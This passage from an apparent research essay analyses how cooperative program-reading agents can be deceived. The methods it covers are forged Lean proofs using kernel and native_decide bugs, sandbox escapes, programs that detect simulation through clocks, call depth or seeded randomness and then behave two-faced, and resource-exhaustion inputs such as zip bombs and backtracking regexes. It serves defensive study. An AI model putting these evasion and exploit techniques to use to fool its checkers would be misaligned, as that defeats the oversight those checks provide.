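Having the proof checker read proofs from a text format matches LangSec's advice to parse the complete input before any other code uses it. The format cannot express a negative natural number or a stray pointer, so the parser can only build well-formed objects.

### When compiled code disagrees with the kernel

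Some statements can be proved by calculation, for instance that a certain program returns C. Lean's kernel can do the calculation itself by applying the logical definitions, but this is slow. With the tactic `native_decide`, Lean instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the result to the proof as an axiom, without the kernel checking it.

If the compiled code and the logical definition disagree about a single value, the two methods together prove a contradiction. Trail of Bits found such a disagreement in a function that extracts part of a string. By definition, the function returns an empty string when the requested byte is at a position far past the end of the string. For an extremely large position, the compiled version returned the whole string instead. One method therefore proved that the result was empty, and the other proved that it contained text. Any statement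 can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The researchers found the bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe memory access behind it in about three hours and repaired the mismatch itself in five days. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists both repairs. *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) had reported another mismatch the year before, in which the kernel computed 2⁶⁴ − 1 for one expression and the compiled code computed 1. A fix followed within five hours.

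Anyone can detect such forgeries by using a Lean command that lists the axioms on which a theorem depends. Legitimate proofs normally depend on at most three standard axioms. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on a fourth, which recorded the result of the compiled calculation. An agent that accepts only the standard axioms would have rejected it even in an unpatched version of Lean. The same rule would not have stopped Hanson's number or the Collatz file, because in those cases the kernel itself accepted a wrong step.

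Refusing compiled calculations is necessary even if Lean's compiler is perfect, because an attacker can make the compiled code disagree with the logic without finding a bug. Lean lets an author attach a separate compiled version to a definition, to replace a slow function with a fast one, and does not require the two to agree. In the January discussion, Hanson defined a value that was true in the logic and false in the compiled code, then used the mismatch to prove False a few lines later.

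An agent that refuses proofs relying on compiled code will lose some honest partners. A proof that a long-running opponent eventually cooperates may consist largely of calculation, which is where compiled code saves the most time. If the opponent's author cannot find a shorter proof, the kernel has to do the whole calculation, and the agent may run out of time before the check finishes.

### Searching for contradictions with a language model

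In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in several checkers. In about 72 hours, with tips from experts, it found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, a Lean checker written in Lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel.

Claude's failure to prove False in Lean's official kernel doesn't show that the kernel was the soundest of the four. The kernel already had a bug that made such a proof possible, since VulnCheck lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 as affected by the Collatz bug. By late August, other people using other models had brought the number of repaired soundness bugs in and around the kernel to eight.

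The number of bugs found in one search mostly reflects how easy the first few were to find. The experts' tips directed the model to particular places. Rocq's kernel has many interacting features, which Carneiro blames for its periodic unsoundness, and Rocq's developers publish a list of past critical bugs that may have given the model leads. Repaired bugs are no longer a danger, so a checker with seven of them may be safer than one that nobody has searched.

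The exact number matters little for an agent, because one proof of False is enough. It matters more that the search took only a few days of a commercial model's time, since the resulting forgery works on every agent with the same checker. Lean's later bugs confirm that finding the first weakness is the hard part. After Selsam reported the flaw in the equality test, an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from it.

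### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

The Lean developers' guide distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes but want a valid result, from malicious ones, whose authors try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. An opponent's proof belongs in this category whatever the opponent's intentions, since the agent cannot know them. The guide describes four checks of increasing strictness:

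| Check | What it establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | the kernel accepted a proof | gaps in earlier theorems, invented axioms |
| List of axioms | no gaps or invented axioms | metaprograms that bypass the kernel |
| lean4checker | the stored proof passes the kernel a second time | malformed files, a statement with a changed meaning |
| Comparator | a proof exported as text passes the kernel and proves the intended statement | bugs in the kernel or the sandbox, errors in the intended statement |

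Lean's developers wrote Comparator for a series of mathematics competitions with AI entrants. The person who wants a proof writes the statement in a challenge file, and the other party supplies a solution file. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool builds each file in a sandbox that limits what the file's code can change, then exports the result to text, also in a sandbox. It then checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, that the solution uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the exported proof.

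Comparing the definitions stops an opponent from changing the theorem's meaning by redefining C or the equals sign. The agent still has to write the correct statement in the challenge file, because Comparator accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Comparator can also let the solution supply a definition that the challenge leaves open, but its guarantee is then weaker. In an example from its documentation, the challenge leaves a blank for whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver can fill the blank with the hypothesis itself and then trivially prove that the two are equivalent. An agent would have the same problem if it asked opponents to state a condition P and prove "I cooperate exactly when P holds", because an opponent could define P as "I cooperate" and supply a valid proof.

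Comparator's users still have to trust that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the code connecting Comparator's steps works, and that the sandbox holds. They can rely less on the kernel by also turning on nanoda, since a forged proof would then have to get past both kernels. The sandbox depends in turn on the operating system and the hardware. At one point, Comparator's instructions included an extra command to guard against a known hole in the sandboxing software.

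Comparator's guarantee also requires that the user has not already built the solution or any other hostile file, because building it could have altered the challenge. An agent in a tournament receives files from many opponents in a row, so it would have to start each check from a clean copy of its system. Otherwise, one opponent's file could change the statement that the next opponent has to prove.

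An agent could avoid running its opponents' metaprograms by accepting only exported text. The opponent's author would then build the proof on their own machine, and the agent would need only a parser and a kernel. But exported proofs are long. In the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), Hanson reports that the export of a one-line theorem, n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1, is 572 lines long because it includes every definition the theorem depends on. An agent with a limit on proof length would have to raise it considerably. The parser would also become part of the trusted computing base, although the book *Type Checking in Lean 4* does not count it as part of the kernel. A participant in the thread points out that a faulty parser could change what a theorem means.

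### A public collection of bad proofs

In January 2026, Breitner announced the Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that runs many checkers on the same exported proofs, some valid and some not. It leaves out sandboxes, .olean files and changed statements, so that each test concerns only whether a given text contains a valid proof.

One of the tests came from a bug in nanoda that is easy to understand. An export file lists, for each inductive type, the rules for calculating with it. A checker is supposed to work out these rules from the type's definition and compare them with the ones in the file. nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves, so they always matched. The arena's page *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes how this led to False:

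- The file defines the natural numbers with a wrong rule for recursion, which always returns the starting value. Addition by recursion then gives x + 1 = x for an unspecified number x.
- For specific numbers, the checker uses its built-in arithmetic, which is correct and gives 1 + 1 = 2.
- Setting x to 1 in the first equation gives 1 + 1 = 1, so 1 = 2.

These are results from the arena for three of the checkers, with the time each took to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics:

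| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | 97 of 97 | 150 of 150 | 34 minutes |
| nanoda | 97 of 97 | 148 of 150 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | 97 of 97 | 143 of 150 | 40 minutes |

The perfect scores on invalid proofs are weak evidence that the checkers have no unknown bugs. Many of the tests record flaws that developers have since fixed, so a current checker should pass them. The tests mainly help to keep old bugs from returning and to find them in new checkers, whose developers tend to make the same mistakes. Writing the tests had uncovered problems in nanoda and lean4lean by February.

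Proof checkers can also reject valid proofs. lean4lean wrongly rejected seven, including a large formal proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations that the other two checkers accept. nanoda's standard limit on memory for nested steps is too low for some of the tests, and the arena raises it sixteenfold, as the page *Checker "nanoda"* explains. With the standard limit, an agent that used nanoda would reject some valid proofs because their steps are nested too deeply.

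Thirty other tests have no official right answer. Lean has no complete written specification apart from the official kernel, and Breitner found it unclear whether other checkers should copy all of that kernel's quirks. nanoda and lean4lean gave opposite answers on two of these tests, and nanoda ran out of time on two more. An honest opponent's proof that depends on one of these unsettled cases could pass one agent's check and fail another's, even if both checkers are sound.

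### What a verified checker proves

Testing can only find bugs that somebody thought to write a test for. Several projects have instead tried to prove that the checker itself is correct.

Carneiro's Lean4Lean project exposed a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel, which the developers then repaired. Carneiro wrote a checker, lean4lean, that closely follows the official kernel's design and runs on all of Mathlib. He also defined Lean's typing rules mathematically and proved that parts of the checker obey them.

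The largest gap, which Carneiro acknowledges, is that the theory does not yet establish which new equations a valid inductive type may introduce, even though the checker handles inductive types. The Collatz bug was in this area, and lean4lean shared it because its code for inductive types is a translation of the official kernel's. A partly verified checker can thus fail in the parts that its proofs do not cover, and an attacker can identify those parts from the project's documentation.

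MetaRocq, a similar project for Rocq, includes a formal account of Rocq's logic and a type checker written and proved correct in Rocq itself. The proof assumes that every calculation in the logic eventually stops. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Carneiro had likewise proved an earlier version of Lean's logic consistent by assuming more than standard set theory. Few mathematicians doubt these assumptions, and the forgeries described here all exploited flaws in code rather than in the logic.

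A proof about a checker's source code also doesn't cover the software that runs the checker. lean4lean is a Lean program and uses Lean's compiler and runtime, so the overflowing reference counter could have corrupted it even if every line of its source were verified. Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, has a proof that its machine code accepts only theorems that follow from the rules of higher-order logic. Errors can still come from the hardware, the operating system or a theorem statement that doesn't match what the user meant.

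An agent's author can also choose a simpler logic. Mathematicians need inductive types and fast arithmetic to build a library like Mathlib, but an agent only needs to check claims of the form "this program halts on this input and returns C", which Peano arithmetic can express. A checker for Peano arithmetic needs none of the features in which Lean's 2026 bugs arose, and would be small enough to verify completely. However, opponents' authors would have to write long proofs with few tools, or write a program that translates proofs from Lean or Rocq into Peano arithmetic. The agent would reject honest cooperators whose authors managed neither.

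## Flaws in interpreters that run the opponent's code

A simulator needs no formal proof because it runs its opponent's code and looks at the answer. Duclaux and colleagues regard a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of what the simulated program does. The interpreter then takes the place of the proof checker, and a fault in it can make the agent accept a defector. The opponent's code is also running while the agent inspects it, which creates a risk that checking an exported proof mostly avoids.

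### One simulation, step by step

In the ε-grounded FairBot, a single line runs the opponent with the agent's own source as input. That line involves five steps:

1. Parse the opponent's text into a program.
2. Build an environment for the program, with memory, a table of names and the library functions it may call.
3. Supply the agent's own source as the input.
4. Run the program until it stops or reaches a limit.
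5. Read the answer as C or D.

The simulator has to provide both containment and fidelity. Containment means that the opponent's code cannot alter the agent or anything else outside the simulation. Fidelity means that the code behaves in the simulation as it will in the match. A simulator that contains the code is still useless if the code acts differently in the match, and one that reproduces its behavior accurately may still let it overwrite the agent's memory.

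An entrant in a 2020 contest attacked the parsing step. *The Darwin Game* (lsusr, 2020) announced a repeated number game between Python programs that could fetch each other's source code. (The 2013 tournament was not, as Glass believed, the only one of its kind. Filan also took part in one for short JavaScript programs.) Several entrants agreed to start their programs with the same code, which cooperated with any program that started the same way, and to add whatever they liked after it.

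In one of the few published attacks on programs that read source code, a member of the group called Multicore tried to get the others' cooperation without running the shared code. The group's check split each text into lines with a Python function that treats an obscure control character, the group separator, as a line break, although Python's own parser does not. Multicore replaced the line breaks in the shared code with this character, starting at a comment. The check turned the characters back into line breaks and found a perfect match, but the interpreter treated everything from the comment onward as one long comment and skipped it. It then ran Multicore's own code, which came next. Finding the trick took more than eight hours, and the program passed the group's official checking tool.

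An agent can also go wrong when it reads the simulated opponent's answer. In Python, an object's own code can control how it compares with other values. An opponent can therefore return an object that counts as equal to anything, and the comparison runs the opponent's code inside the agent. Copying the answer unchecked is no safer, because if the simulated program returns the word "Cooperate" instead of C, the agent's own answer is invalid. An agent should accept only the exact values C and D, as plain data, and treat everything else as D.

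### How hostile code gets out

The simplest escape uses names that the agent and the simulated code share. In 2013 nshepperd realised that a simulated program could have redefined `if` for the program simulating it. Python has a similar weakness when both programs run in one process, because they use the same copies of the library modules.

Suppose an ε-grounded FairBot uses the standard library to draw a random number between 0 and 1, and cooperates without simulating its opponent if the number is below ε. During a simulation, the opponent's code replaces the library's function with one that always returns 0. The current match is unaffected because the agent has already drawn its number, but in every later match in the same process, the agent will cooperate without running a simulation.

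Separate namespaces do not protect an agent if the code it simulates receives an object through which it can reach the agent. The example programs in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* are Python objects, and each passes itself to its opponent as a working object instead of as text. This keeps the examples short, but a hostile opponent could use the object to replace the agent's method for choosing an action. Passing only text avoids this.

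The JavaScript sandbox vm2 shows how hard it is to control such references when code inside and outside the sandbox has to exchange objects. Every ordinary JavaScript object gives access to the function that constructed it, and through that to a function that turns text into running code. Sandboxed code that obtains one object from outside the sandbox can therefore run code there. To prevent this, vm2 wraps each object that crosses the boundary. Its maintainers gave up the project in 2023 after a series of sandbox escapes, but later revived it.

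In January 2026, vm2's maintainers fixed another escape, this one involving promises, which are objects that stand for a result that will arrive later. vm2 protected the error handlers of its own version of promises, but JavaScript's asynchronous functions return the built-in version, whose handlers vm2 did not protect. Sandboxed code could cause an error in such a function, receive an unwrapped error object and use it to escape the sandbox.

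A sandbox is also vulnerable to bugs in the interpreter it runs on. RestrictedPython rewrites a program so that every access to an object's fields goes through a check. In January 2025 its developers announced that code could get around these checks because of a bug in Python. In versions 3.11 to 3.13.1, a construct for handling several errors at once could make the interpreter mistake an object of one type for another. The developers banned the construct, so a simulator that relied on RestrictedPython could no longer run an honest opponent that used it.

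Compilers that translate code for speed can make similar mistakes. WebAssembly, an instruction format for running untrusted programs, gives each program its own block of memory and only 32-bit addresses within that block. Because the addresses are short, the runtime Wasmtime can leave a gap after each block to catch most stray accesses instead of checking each one. In March 2023 its developers fixed a bug in the compiler, which had merged two steps of an address calculation and kept bits it should have discarded. The bug let a program reach memory up to 34 gigabytes from the start of its block. That region can contain other programs' memory, so a simulated opponent could have altered a different simulation.

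Another approach is to verify code before it runs, as Linux does with eBPF programs, which run inside the core of the operating system. The eBPF verifier follows the paths through a program and tracks which values each variable can have, but to save time it skips a path if it has already found an equivalent situation safe. In 2023 Google researchers discovered that the verifier sometimes treated two situations as equivalent when they differed in a way that affected safety. It then skipped a path it should have examined, and the program could read and write the operating system's own memory. The flaw in the equality test of Lean's kernel was similar.

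Linux's developers fixed the bug. Most Linux systems also let only privileged users load eBPF programs, because researchers kept finding such flaws. That restriction would not work for a simulator, because its purpose is to run code from strangers.

All these cases come from ordinary software, and the developers have released fixes for all of them. They show that hostile code can escape even when the simulator's own source contains no mistake, but not how often a simulator would fail. Code that escapes and controls the agent's process can force the agent to cooperate, and it can also read any secrets the agent holds and interfere with its later matches.

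### How code detects a simulation

In Duclaux and colleagues' theory, running a program is a fixed function, so the same two programs always produce the same action. On a real computer, a program can also react to things other than its opponent's source. If any of these differ between the simulation and the match, the program can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the match.

A clock, for example, can reveal a simulation, because the agent needs time to prepare it and the simulated program therefore starts later than the real one. The agent can supply a false clock to hide this. Before the 2013 tournament, a participant suggested writing an interpreter in which time ran about a hundred times faster, so that a program that used up its ten seconds would finish in a tenth of a second. But a program can detect such a clock by timing a calculation that normally takes a millisecond and checking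 whether it appears to take a hundred.

A program can use call depth, rather than a clock, to detect that it is being simulated. Interpreters limit how deeply function calls can be nested, and Python's default limit is 1,000. If the agent has 40 calls open when it starts the opponent's code in the same interpreter, the simulated program reaches the limit 40 calls early. Another participant pointed out that a program can detect this by nesting calls until an error occurs and then catching the error.

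Random numbers can also reveal a simulation. An agent's author may start the random number generator from a fixed value to make simulations repeatable. Since the agent's code is public, the opponent's author can use this value to work out the first few numbers the generator produces. If the opponent's program receives exactly those numbers, it is almost certainly in a simulation. Fresh random numbers remove this clue, but the agent then cannot predict a program that acts at random.

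Some agents change the opponent's code before they inspect it, which can make a defector look cooperative even if the defector detects nothing. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes an agent that tries to avoid endless mutual simulation by replacing every simulation in the opponent's code with the answer C. The agent cooperates if the edited program can no longer return D.

The post gives a program that defeats this design by cooperating only if its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot. The agent would not, so the program defects in the match. But the edit also replaces this simulation with C, so the edited program cooperates. The author fixes this by replacing only simulations of the opponent playing against the program itself. The agent may then miss a simulation if the program first stores its opponent under another name, so the author would have to ban such renaming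 too.

Before the 2013 tournament, participants also debated whether the organiser should give each program its own source code. One objected that a program could then check a digital signature in the text to recognise an altered copy of itself. Another replied that a simulator could give the altered copy the original text instead. The organiser left the rule unchanged.

### What a two-faced program earns

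Let s be the probability that a program cooperates in a simulation, and r the probability that it cooperates in the match. An ε-grounded FairBot facing it cooperates with probability

P = ε + (1 − ε)s.

Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, so the average payoffs are

- agent: 1 + 2r − P
- opponent: 1 + 2P − r

With ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Opponent | s | r | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
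|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Detects every simulation and cooperates only there | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Detects 40% of simulations | 0.4 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.92 |
| Detects 50% of simulations | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Cooperates, but fails in the simulator | 0 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.2 |

The two-faced program does better than an honest one when P exceeds 1/2, the same threshold as for forged proofs. To exceed that threshold here, it must detect more than 4/9 of simulations, or about 44%. False alarms raise the required detection rate, because a program that mistakes the real match for a simulation cooperates in it. If it makes this mistake in 20% of matches, it must detect more than 56% of simulations.

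The bottom row shows what can happen if the simulator lacks something an honest program needs, such as a library. The program crashes in the simulation, so the agent usually defects against it, even though it would have cooperated. As with other false rejections, the agent benefits from the error only if the other program's author fails to foresee it.

If a program cannot tell a simulation from the match, s and r are equal. Its payoff is then 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)r, which increases with r if ε is below 1/2, so it does best by always cooperating. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld applied similar reasoning to a program that faces CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates whatever the program does, but defecting could still lower the program's payoff, because it may be running inside a simulation by another agent that will base its own choice on the result.

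An agent can run several simulations and cooperate only if all of them return C. Against a program that detects each simulation independently with probability 1/2, running three simulations reduces P from 0.55 to about 0.21, and the program earns 1.43 instead of 2.1. But repetition doesn't help against a program that measures call depth, because the same clue is present in every simulation. Repetition also requires more computation when the opponent is an honest simulator, because each simulation may start several more.

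### What the equilibrium results assume

Oesterheld proved that a program like the ε-grounded FairBot inherits the properties of the strategy it is modelled on, such as tit for tat. Unlike tit for tat, which responds to a real move, the program responds to a simulated one, so the proof applies only if the simulated opponent chooses C exactly as often as the real one would. A two-faced program violates this condition by behaving differently when it is simulated.

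The result also depends on where the random numbers come from. In a later note, Oesterheld models a random program as a deterministic program that receives an endless string of random bits. With ε = 1/8, for example, the FairBot cooperates if its first three bits are all 0, and otherwise runs its opponent.

Suppose two of these FairBots meet, and the implementation passes the same bits to each simulated copy. If the bits begin 101, the outer program starts a simulation. The copy also receives 101, so it starts another, and so does every copy after it. The chain never ends unless the first program cooperates at once, which happens in one case in eight. The theorem holds only if each copy gets fresh bits.

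Cooper and colleagues deliberately control the random numbers instead. Their programs are deterministic and receive a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 as an input. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and simulates the other programs that many times on shortened versions of the sequence. Take ε = 0.1 and a sequence that begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05:

- The program finds two numbers before 0.05, so it plans two rounds of simulation.
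- In the first round, it passes on the sequence from 0.05 onwards. The simulated programs find a number below ε straight away and make their opening move.
- In the second round, it passes on the sequence from 0.4 onwards. The simulated programs find one number before 0.05 and look at one earlier round.

A program that receives a sequence starting with 0.4 cannot determine whether 0.7 came before it. It may be running in the match or in a simulation, just as a player in a repeated game may not know whether another round will follow. Cooper and colleagues conclude from this that a program cannot detect that it is being simulated. On a real computer, the argument would fail if the program could use the call depth to determine how many programs are running above it.

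In one version of the game studied by Cooper and colleagues, all players share a random sequence and each also has a private one. An agent cannot predict an opponent's answer if it depends on the opponent's private numbers, so the agent needs to detect this dependence. By Rice's theorem, no routine can always do so. They therefore use an interpreter that returns a warning symbol whenever a program reads its private numbers, even if its answer doesn't depend on them. An agent can punish this warning as it would a defection. But a real program can also get random numbers from other sources, such as the last digits of a clock or the order in which two threads finish. It would then act at random without triggering the warning.

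| Assumption | Who needs it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program does not change the agent | both | shared names, leaked objects, memory errors |
| The simulated program acts like the real one | both | any difference the program can detect |
| Each simulated copy gets fresh random bits | Oesterheld | reused random numbers |
| A program cannot see how many simulations it is inside | Cooper and colleagues | call depth, clocks |
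| Reading private random numbers is always visible | Cooper and colleagues, with a shared sequence | clocks, threads |

Cooper and colleagues also require that a "simulationist" program use its opponents only by running them, and only against other simulationist programs. Without the second condition, a program could run its opponent against a helper program that reads the opponent's text and cooperates only if the text contains a certain word. An opponent that copies the helper's move would then reveal whether its text contains that word.

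Even with a perfect interpreter, one flaw remains when players have no shared random numbers. In an example with three pirates, each gets 10 gold pieces if all cooperate. One pirate submits a program that defects when a particular number in its random sequence is below 3/4. The other pirates' programs run it several times on shortened sequences, but these all contain the same number at that point, so each run gives the same answer. In a quarter of matches, all of another pirate's simulations show cooperation, however many there are. In the match itself, the program receives a different sequence and may defect. This raises the first pirate's average to more than 10.6 gold pieces, whatever punishment the others choose.

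This gap does not affect the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. Each player's action adds or removes a fixed number of points, whatever the other player does, and Cooper and colleagues prove that their method works for all such games. A program that defects with probability q gains q points by defecting. Its opponent punishes it with probability (1 − ε)q, so it loses 2(1 − ε)q points, which is more than it gained if ε is below 1/2.

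### Removing the differences

After the 2013 tournament, participants in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* suggested a language with no timing functions or threads and only a short list of approved libraries. One of them proposed a restricted form of Python that would also ban changes to global variables and inspection of the call stack. Together these rules would remove most of the clues described above. Programs could still act at random if the referee supplied random numbers as an ordinary input.

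The language also has to stop programs from catching the error for exceeding the limit on open calls. A program that exceeds the limit to measure call depth then ends without an answer, and an agent that defects when this happens loses nothing. But an honest program that nests its calls deeply may also fail in the simulation, unless it is allowed as many open calls there as in the match.

Less obvious differences between the simulation and the match can remain. Python assigns new hash values to strings each time it starts, which can change the order in which a program loops over a set of strings. This can make the program unpredictable, but it doesn't show which run is the match. In WebAssembly, some bits in the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, may depend on the processor. If the simulation and the match run on different kinds of processor, a program may be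 able to use these bits to tell them apart.

A stricter language excludes some honest opponents. For example, a language without a clock would exclude BudgetBot, which times out its opponent after one second. A participant in the 2013 discussion asked about allowing only loops whose length is fixed in advance. Another objected that the language had to be powerful enough to run any valid program, because many entries simulated their opponents.

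In the 2020 contest, Multicore's program used a much cruder restriction. It tested sequences of its next few moves against a simulated copy of the opponent and chose the best. Multicore worried that opponents might contain "landmines", code that would get any simulator disqualified. The program therefore simulated only opponents whose source contained at most two opening parentheses, the number needed to define the two required functions. That left none for calling `exec`, which runs text as code, or for generating random numbers.

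The filter would not work if opponents could read it. An endless loop can be written without parentheses, and an opponent could start one only after a sequence of moves that a simulator would try but that would rarely occur in play. Multicore suspected that code like this might get through and relied partly on having told nobody about the filter. The filter also ruled out simulating any honest opponent that called even one function.

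### Isolating the simulation

An agent can limit the damage from an escape by running each simulation in a separate process, without access to files, the network or the agent's memory. The process receives two texts and returns a single character, C or D, and the agent then shuts it down. Code that breaks out of the interpreter controls only this process. It can make the process report C, but any opponent can do that without escaping, simply by returning C. Escaping still helps the code tell a simulation from the match, because it can then inspect the process.

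The agent still has to trust the operating system, and the eBPF bug shows that hostile code can sometimes reach it. An honest opponent may also need to run the agent, which may need to run the opponent again, so sandboxed code must be able to start another simulation. Sandboxes normally forbid starting new processes, but a program outside the sandbox can accept a source text and an input, run the source on that input in a new process, and return the answer. Starting a process takes far longer than calling a function, so long chains of simulations run more slowly.

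A small interpreter has less code that could contain bugs, especially if it does not compile programs for speed. WasmRef-Isabelle, a WebAssembly interpreter, also has a formal proof that it follows the language's definition. Such a proof would exclude errors like Wasmtime's faulty address calculation, but the interpreter could still give programs access to a clock if the definition allows one. Simple interpreters are also usually many times slower than compiled code.

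Speeding up a simulator means that the agent must trust more code. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler could recognise two ε-grounded FairBots and work out the result without running the whole chain. The shortcut is correct for this pair, since every chain ends in C. But another opponent might resemble a FairBot closely enough to trigger the shortcut and still return D when run. To rule this out, the compiler has to prove that the shortcut applies or recognise the program's exact text, which brings back the weaknesses of proof checkers or of text matching.

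### Running the match like a simulation

The referee can achieve fidelity most directly by running the match in the same environment as the simulations. It provides one function that takes a program, an input and some random numbers, and returns C or D. Agents call this function to simulate their opponents, and the referee calls it to play the match. The simulations and the match then use the same interpreter version, libraries and starting state.

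The agent has to supply its exact source as the input. If it uses a shortened copy or a stand-in, the opponent can detect the difference without any help from the interpreter. The agent also has to choose random numbers in the same way as the referee, so that they reveal nothing.

An agent cannot arrange this alone, because it does not control how its opponent runs in the match. A tournament organiser can arrange it. If two companies ran their programs on their own computers, each would need assurance that the other used the agreed environment and the published code. Otherwise a program could read a setting on its owner's computer and defect only there, and no simulation elsewhere would reveal it.

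A shared environment also cannot give every simulation as much time and memory as the match, because the agent must run the simulation within its own allowance. An opponent can exploit this without reading a clock, by doing enough work before it answers that it finishes in the match but not in the simulation.

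## Opponents built to use up time or memory

An opponent can defeat the recognition routine without fooling it, by keeping it busy until time or memory runs out. Security researchers call this an algorithmic complexity attack when a small, easily produced input forces a program into a very large computation. A short text can describe something much larger than itself, as "a billion zeros" does. A routine that searches among alternatives may have to try every combination before it stops, and a one-line program can run forever. Limiting the length of an opponent's source code therefore does little to limit the work of inspecting it.

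Among source-reading agents, Quinn's nine-second delay in the 2013 tournament is still the clearest attempt to use up an opponent's time or memory. The parser attacks described here come from ordinary software.

### Texts that expand

XML, a common data format, lets an author define abbreviations and use them in later definitions. In an attack known as "billion laughs", the first abbreviation stands for "lol", the second for ten copies of the first, the third for ten copies of the second, and so on. The tenth stands for 10⁹ copies of "lol". The file takes up less than a kilobyte, but a parser that writes out the tenth abbreviation in full needs about 3 gigabytes of memory, and each further abbreviation multiplies that by ten.

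An agent runs the same risk if its opponent's language has macros (abbreviations for pieces of code) and the agent expands them all before reading the program. CBCL's rule against self-reference would not stop the attack, because no abbreviation in it refers to itself, but CBCL's limit of 8,192 characters of expanded text would. A limit on nesting alone is not enough, because an attacker can turn about 200 kilobytes into 2.5 gigabytes by defining one abbreviation of 50,000 characters and using it 50,000 times.

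Compressed files are a danger if a contest accepts programs as archives. The usual compression method shrinks data by a factor of about 1,000 at most, and older "zip bombs" exceeded this limit by putting archives inside archives. Fifield's *A better zip bomb* instead describes an archive whose files overlap, so that they share the same compressed data. Ten megabytes then expand to 281 terabytes in a single round of decompression.

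Virus scanners have to open such archives because they inspect files from strangers. Böck (2019) reported in *clamav*, a notice to a security mailing list, that Fifield's examples caused extremely long scans in the scanner ClamAV. When ClamAV ran as a background service, interrupting the scan did not stop the load on the processor. An agent with this fault would have less time for its next opponent because it would still be processing the one it had given up on.

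### Patterns that backtrack

The 2013 keyword bot looked for fixed words. A more flexible bot might use regular expressions, patterns that can each match many different texts. For example, `(aa*)*` matches any number of groups of one or more a's. Many pattern-matching engines try one way of matching and, if it fails, go back and try another.

Suppose the text is a run of n a's followed by a b, and the pattern has to match all of it. The b makes a match impossible, but the engine discovers this only after trying every way to divide the a's into groups. Three a's divide in four ways (aaa, aa+a, a+aa and a+a+a), and each further a doubles the number, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to divide n of them. An engine that tries 100 million ways per second would need these times:

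| Number of a's | Ways to divide them | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 524,288 | 0.005 seconds |
| 31 | 1.07 billion | 11 seconds |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.5 hours |
| 50 | 563 trillion | 65 days |

At that speed, a comment with 31 a's in it would have pushed such a bot past the ten-second limit of the 2013 tournament.

*SoK* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2024), a review of these attacks, lists three conditions for success: an engine that backtracks, an ambiguous pattern, and input that the attacker controls. A source-reading agent always meets the third, and an attacker can read its public code to see whether it meets the other two. The same failure can also happen by accident. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Cloudflare, 2019) describes an update to the internet company's firewall containing a pattern that backtracked so much that it used up the processors serving web traffic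 and brought down the company's core services.

A regular expression engine can avoid backtracking by reading the text once and tracking every place in the pattern it might have reached. Its running time then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but some useful features, such as requiring the same word to appear twice, become hard to support. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that many mainstream engines now have some defence, though not always one that guarantees proportional time. They also found that almost no study had tried such attacks on real systems, so the long list of published vulnerabilities is a poor guide to how often an attack would work.

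### Names that collide

Parsers and interpreters commonly look up names in hash tables. A hash function turns each name into a number, which determines the list where the program stores the name. With ordinary names the lists stay short. If n names all go in the same list, the program has to compare each new name with all the earlier ones, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 4 billion for 90,000 names.

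In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed that an attacker needs little computation to find names that collide in a hash table. In half an hour on a 450 MHz processor, they found 46 eight-letter strings that Perl's hash function mapped to zero. Joining any three of them, with repeats allowed, also produced a string that mapped to zero, so they had 46³ = 97,336 colliding strings without further search. Loading 90,000 of these into Perl took 6,506 seconds. Strings of the same length that collided only in a different version of Perl took less than 2 seconds to load.

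The work grows with the square of the number of names, so a tenth as many names would have taken about 65 seconds. A strict limit on an opponent's length therefore helps more here than against the billion laughs attack. The full remedy is to mix a new secret random key into the hash function each time the program starts. This suits a source-reading agent because the key need not appear in its public code. However, the agent loses this protection if it fixes the key in advance to make its simulations repeatable.

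Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that inspects network traffic for signs of intrusion. Using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, they made it miss 71% of the traffic. They note that an attacker could do this first to hide a second attack. An agent that inspects several opponents on one machine has a similar weakness, since one opponent's code can use up the time the agent needs to inspect another.

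### A verified program with an unverified parser

Formal proofs can rule out faults of this kind, but only if someone states and proves the right property. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

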